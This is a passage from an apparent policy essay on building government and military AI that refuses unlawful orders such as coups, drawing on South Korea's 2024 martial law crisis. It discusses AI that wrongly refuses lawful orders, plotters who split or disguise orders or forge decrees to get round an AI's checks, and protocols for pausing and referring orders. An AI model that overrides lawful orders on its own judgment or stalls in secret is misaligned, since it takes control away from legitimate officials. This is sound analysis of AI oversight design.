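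A government cannot function if its forces stop whenever they dislike an order. If armed men stormed the Assembly, the defence minister might order AI soldiers to go in and get everyone out, and that order could use nearly the same words as one meant to stop a vote. If the AI refused, legislators could die. Forethought acknowledges that it is difficult to set meaningful limits on government AI without making it refuse too much.

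Copies of one model make this worse. Suppose an operation needs five commanders, and each wrongly refuses a lawful order 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All five would refuse about three times in a billion. If five copies of one AI with the same error rate replaced them, all five would refuse together 2 per cent of the time, and the government would have no commander to carry out the order.

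Copying can also weaken the protection against a coup. Suppose a plot needs five human commanders, each of whom independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, and it fails if any of them refuses. It then fails 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Five identical copies of an AI are only as reliable as one, so the AI would have to refuse more than 83 per cent of the time to do better than the five commanders. A well-trained AI probably could if the order were to drag legislators out of a chamber, but nobody knows whether it could if the order were cleverly worded.

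Using several different models would help less than it seems to, because their interpretations of the law are often similar. Keeping some units of human soldiers would help more, because they could carry out a lawful order that the AI had wrongly refused and could still refuse an unlawful one.

### Making a coup look lawful

A plotter who knows that the AI refuses only obvious crimes will try to disguise his, perhaps by splitting it among several AIs. He could order one to fly soldiers across the city, another to guard some servers and a third to check identity cards at a gate, without giving any of them the whole plan. The Korean court acquitted the officer responsible for the helicopters because it lacked evidence that he knew of martial law in advance or understood its purpose. An AI that coordinated all the units would have had much more information than he did, so designers should let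 the separate systems compare their orders.

A president can also manufacture an emergency. Prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that the appeals court reduced his punishment for the operation by seven years. If North Korea had retaliated, an AI checking whether the country faced a military threat would have correctly concluded that it did.

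After martial law ended, Han signed a proclamation that covered up legal flaws in the original procedure. An AI that only checked whether the right document existed could have accepted it. An AI should therefore record when each document arrived and ignore any that arrived after the act it was supposed to authorise.

Manipulation can also work in the other direction. A foreign enemy about to invade might forge a decree dissolving the legislature to convince the defending army's AI that its own government was staging a coup. If the AI then refused to fight, even briefly, the country could lose the war.

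A partial answer is to define "obvious" by what an order does instead of by the reasons given for it. The legislature could write a short list in advance, with items such as using force to stop it from meeting or voting, or arresting judges and legislators without a warrant. In Seoul, the AI would not have needed to decide whether anti-state forces existed. The constitution gives the Assembly the power to end martial law even in a real emergency, so no emergency could justify stopping the vote. A list that covers only the use of force against a country's own institutions would also never require an army to stop fighting an invader, whatever decree the enemy forged.

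The list would miss anything its writers had not imagined, and a plotter could read it to find the gaps. He might cut the power to the chamber instead of sending soldiers, or hold the legislators' trains outside the city. But he would have to look for such workarounds under time pressure, and each would be slower and less certain to work than ordering soldiers through a window.

### Pausing and asking

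Even when the AI refuses an order, it can often leave the final decision to someone else. As with the Saturday flight, it could pause and refer the order to a duty judge or, in this case, to the legislature. Forethought has made a related proposal for software that would automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies such as congressional committees. Here the AI would flag suspicious orders from people.

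The AI could resolve the case of the armed men in the Assembly by asking the Speaker whether the legislators needed rescuing or were trying to vote. The Speaker was in the building on 4 December 2024, so the AI could have had an answer soon after the soldiers reached the window. If it had then paused for an hour, the legislators would have had time to vote.

Designers would have to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the AI resumes after an hour, a plotter could cut the phone lines and wait, but if it never resumes, an enemy could paralyse the army by cutting the same lines. The answer could depend on the order. For the few acts on the legislature's list, the AI would wait until someone answered, while human units remained free to act. For other serious doubts, it would pause briefly, alert people who could go to court, and then carry on. An AI that shoots down missiles should not pause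 to consult anyone.

A pause also warns the plotter, who may spend the hour switching off the AI or finding soldiers who will do the job. Half-hearted soldiers give less warning, because their commander may not realise they are stalling. But it would be a mistake to build an AI that stalls in secret, because officials could never tell whether it was broken, mistaken or resisting them. The AI should refuse openly and alert the legislature to the order at the same moment.

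Whoever answers must also be independent of the person who gave the order. In South Korea, the opposition controlled the Assembly, and even the leader of Yoon's own party called for an end to martial law. In El Salvador, Bukele's party controlled both the legislature and the Constitutional Chamber, so an AI that paused to ask either one would probably have received permission to continue.
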